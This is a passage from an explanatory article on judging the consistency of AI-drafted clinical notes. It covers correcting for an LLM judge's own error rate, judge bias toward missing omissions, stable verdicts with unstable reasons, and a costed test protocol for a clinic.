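
For yes-or-no checks, simple subtraction doesn't quite work, because two errors can cancel out. Let s be the chance that two verdicts on the same note disagree, and D the observed disagreement between verdicts on notes from different runs. If the judge's errors are independent and equally likely on every note, the real disagreement between notes is

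$$d=\frac{D-s}{1-2s}.$$

A judge that gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time will, when it judges the same text twice, give two different verdicts 18% of the time. If its verdicts suggest that 25% of pairs of notes disagree about a fact, the true rate is about 11%.

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, is a good example of reporting the scorer's variation. The researchers ran their judge ten times on 200 items per task and calculated a 95% interval for each average score. The intervals were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones. But neighbouring models in the rankings often differed by no more than the width of an interval, so the researchers recommend reading the rankings as broad tiers.

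Repeating the judge can't reveal a constant bias, because "replication sharpens a biased estimate" (*LLM Judges as Raters*). In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short answers for required points. It accepted 10.4% of missing points but rejected only 0.1% of those present. A judge like this would miss some omissions in clinical notes. Only notes with known contents can expose the bias. Reports should give the two error rates separately, because an overall accuracy of about 95% wouldn't show which error is more common.

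### Stable verdicts with unstable reasons

A judge can also give the same verdict every time for different reasons. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, had four models check 320 human resources texts, such as performance reviews, against lists of yes-or-no questions. Each model checked every text 90 times at temperature 0. On average, more than 99% of the verdicts agreed.

The explanations were much less stable for some questions. When the judges checked whether a performance review had at most 200 words, the most common word count appeared in only about 19% of the runs. A judge might report 185 words in one run and 192 in another. Both counts support a "yes", so the verdict looks reliable even though at least one count is wrong. For questions about which facts appeared in the text, the judges usually cited the same evidence in more than 90% of the runs.

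This supports the warning about counting, but the evidence is weaker for matters of style, where the most common reason appeared in 35% to 83% of the runs. The software grouped explanations by similarity of wording, with a strict threshold, so it may have counted one reason phrased in two ways as two reasons. The measure also depends on the number of runs. With five runs, the most common reason can't have a share below 20%. For the word-count question, its share was 33% with five runs but 19% with 90.

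Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for anything it can check exactly. A program can count words or compare two doses once someone has extracted them. For the remaining checks, the judge should quote the sentence that supports each verdict. If the judge marks Russell's allergy as present in the note but quotes a different sentence on each run, a person should look at the note.

### A protocol for clinical notes

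Suppose a clinic wants to test one template before adopting it. It collects 100 transcripts of consultations typical of its patients. For each one, a language model drafts a list of about 12 facts that must not change, such as the diagnosis, doses, allergies and planned tests. A clinician corrects the lists before anyone generates a note. Savkov's clinicians took five minutes to read someone else's checklist, and at that rate correcting all 100 lists takes a little over eight hours.

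Every run starts in a fresh context, with the same prompt and saved transcript. The tester records the full prompt, the model version, the company or computer hosting it, the date and all the settings, and notes any settings that the provider doesn't disclose. The results include all outputs, even incomplete ones. Mustahsan and colleagues suggest publishing this information on a standard card, along with the number of runs, the scoring rules and known limitations.

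The clinic then runs three tests:

| Test | Consultations | Runs each | Notes | Pairs of notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed setting, all consultations | 100 | 5 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Deployed setting, riskiest consultations | 10 | 60 | 600 | 17,700 |
| Temperature 0, if available | 20 | 5 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | – | – | 1,200 | 18,900 |

The test on all 100 consultations estimates how well notes usually agree. The 60-run test is meant to catch rare errors in consultations that seem likely to cause trouble, such as those with several drugs or a corrected dose. If all 60 notes for one of these consultations are correct, the upper limit on its error rate is 4.9%. Even so, if all ten consultations had a 5% error rate, there would be a 38% chance of seeing no errors in at least one of them. Because the clinic chose these consultations for their difficulty, their results shouldn't go into the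 overall average.

If notes contradict each other only at the deployed setting and not at temperature 0, sampling is the likely cause. If they also contradict each other at temperature 0, sampling can't explain those contradictions, and the clinic should look at the server or the model.

Checking 12 facts in each of 1,200 notes takes 14,400 checks. The results show which notes agree on which facts, so the clinic doesn't need to compare all 18,900 pairs. To measure how much the judge's answers vary between repeats, the clinic can have it check 50 of the notes four more times, adding 2,400 checks. Fox and colleagues spent about $530 on model calls to search 565 notes for errors and verify them. At the same rate, 1,200 notes would cost about $1,100, although the clinic's checks are simpler.

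A clinician then reviews every apparent contradiction and one randomly chosen note from each of 60 consultations in the first test. The random sample matters because judges often overlook missing facts. Reviewing this sample takes 15 hours at 15 minutes per note. If the clinician finds no serious error that the judge missed, the upper limit on the share of notes with such an error is again 4.9%.

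The report should give the median agreement per consultation and the average, with an interval from resampling consultations. It should also give the share of consultations in which any of the five notes changed or omitted a listed fact, and describe the worst cases in full, for example that Russell's dose was 5 mg in 57 of 60 notes and 15 mg in three. Bjarnason and colleagues also recommend reporting the probability that several runs all succeed. Russell's dose is right in 95% of the notes, but five notes picked at random from the 60 have only a 77% chance of all giving the right dose.
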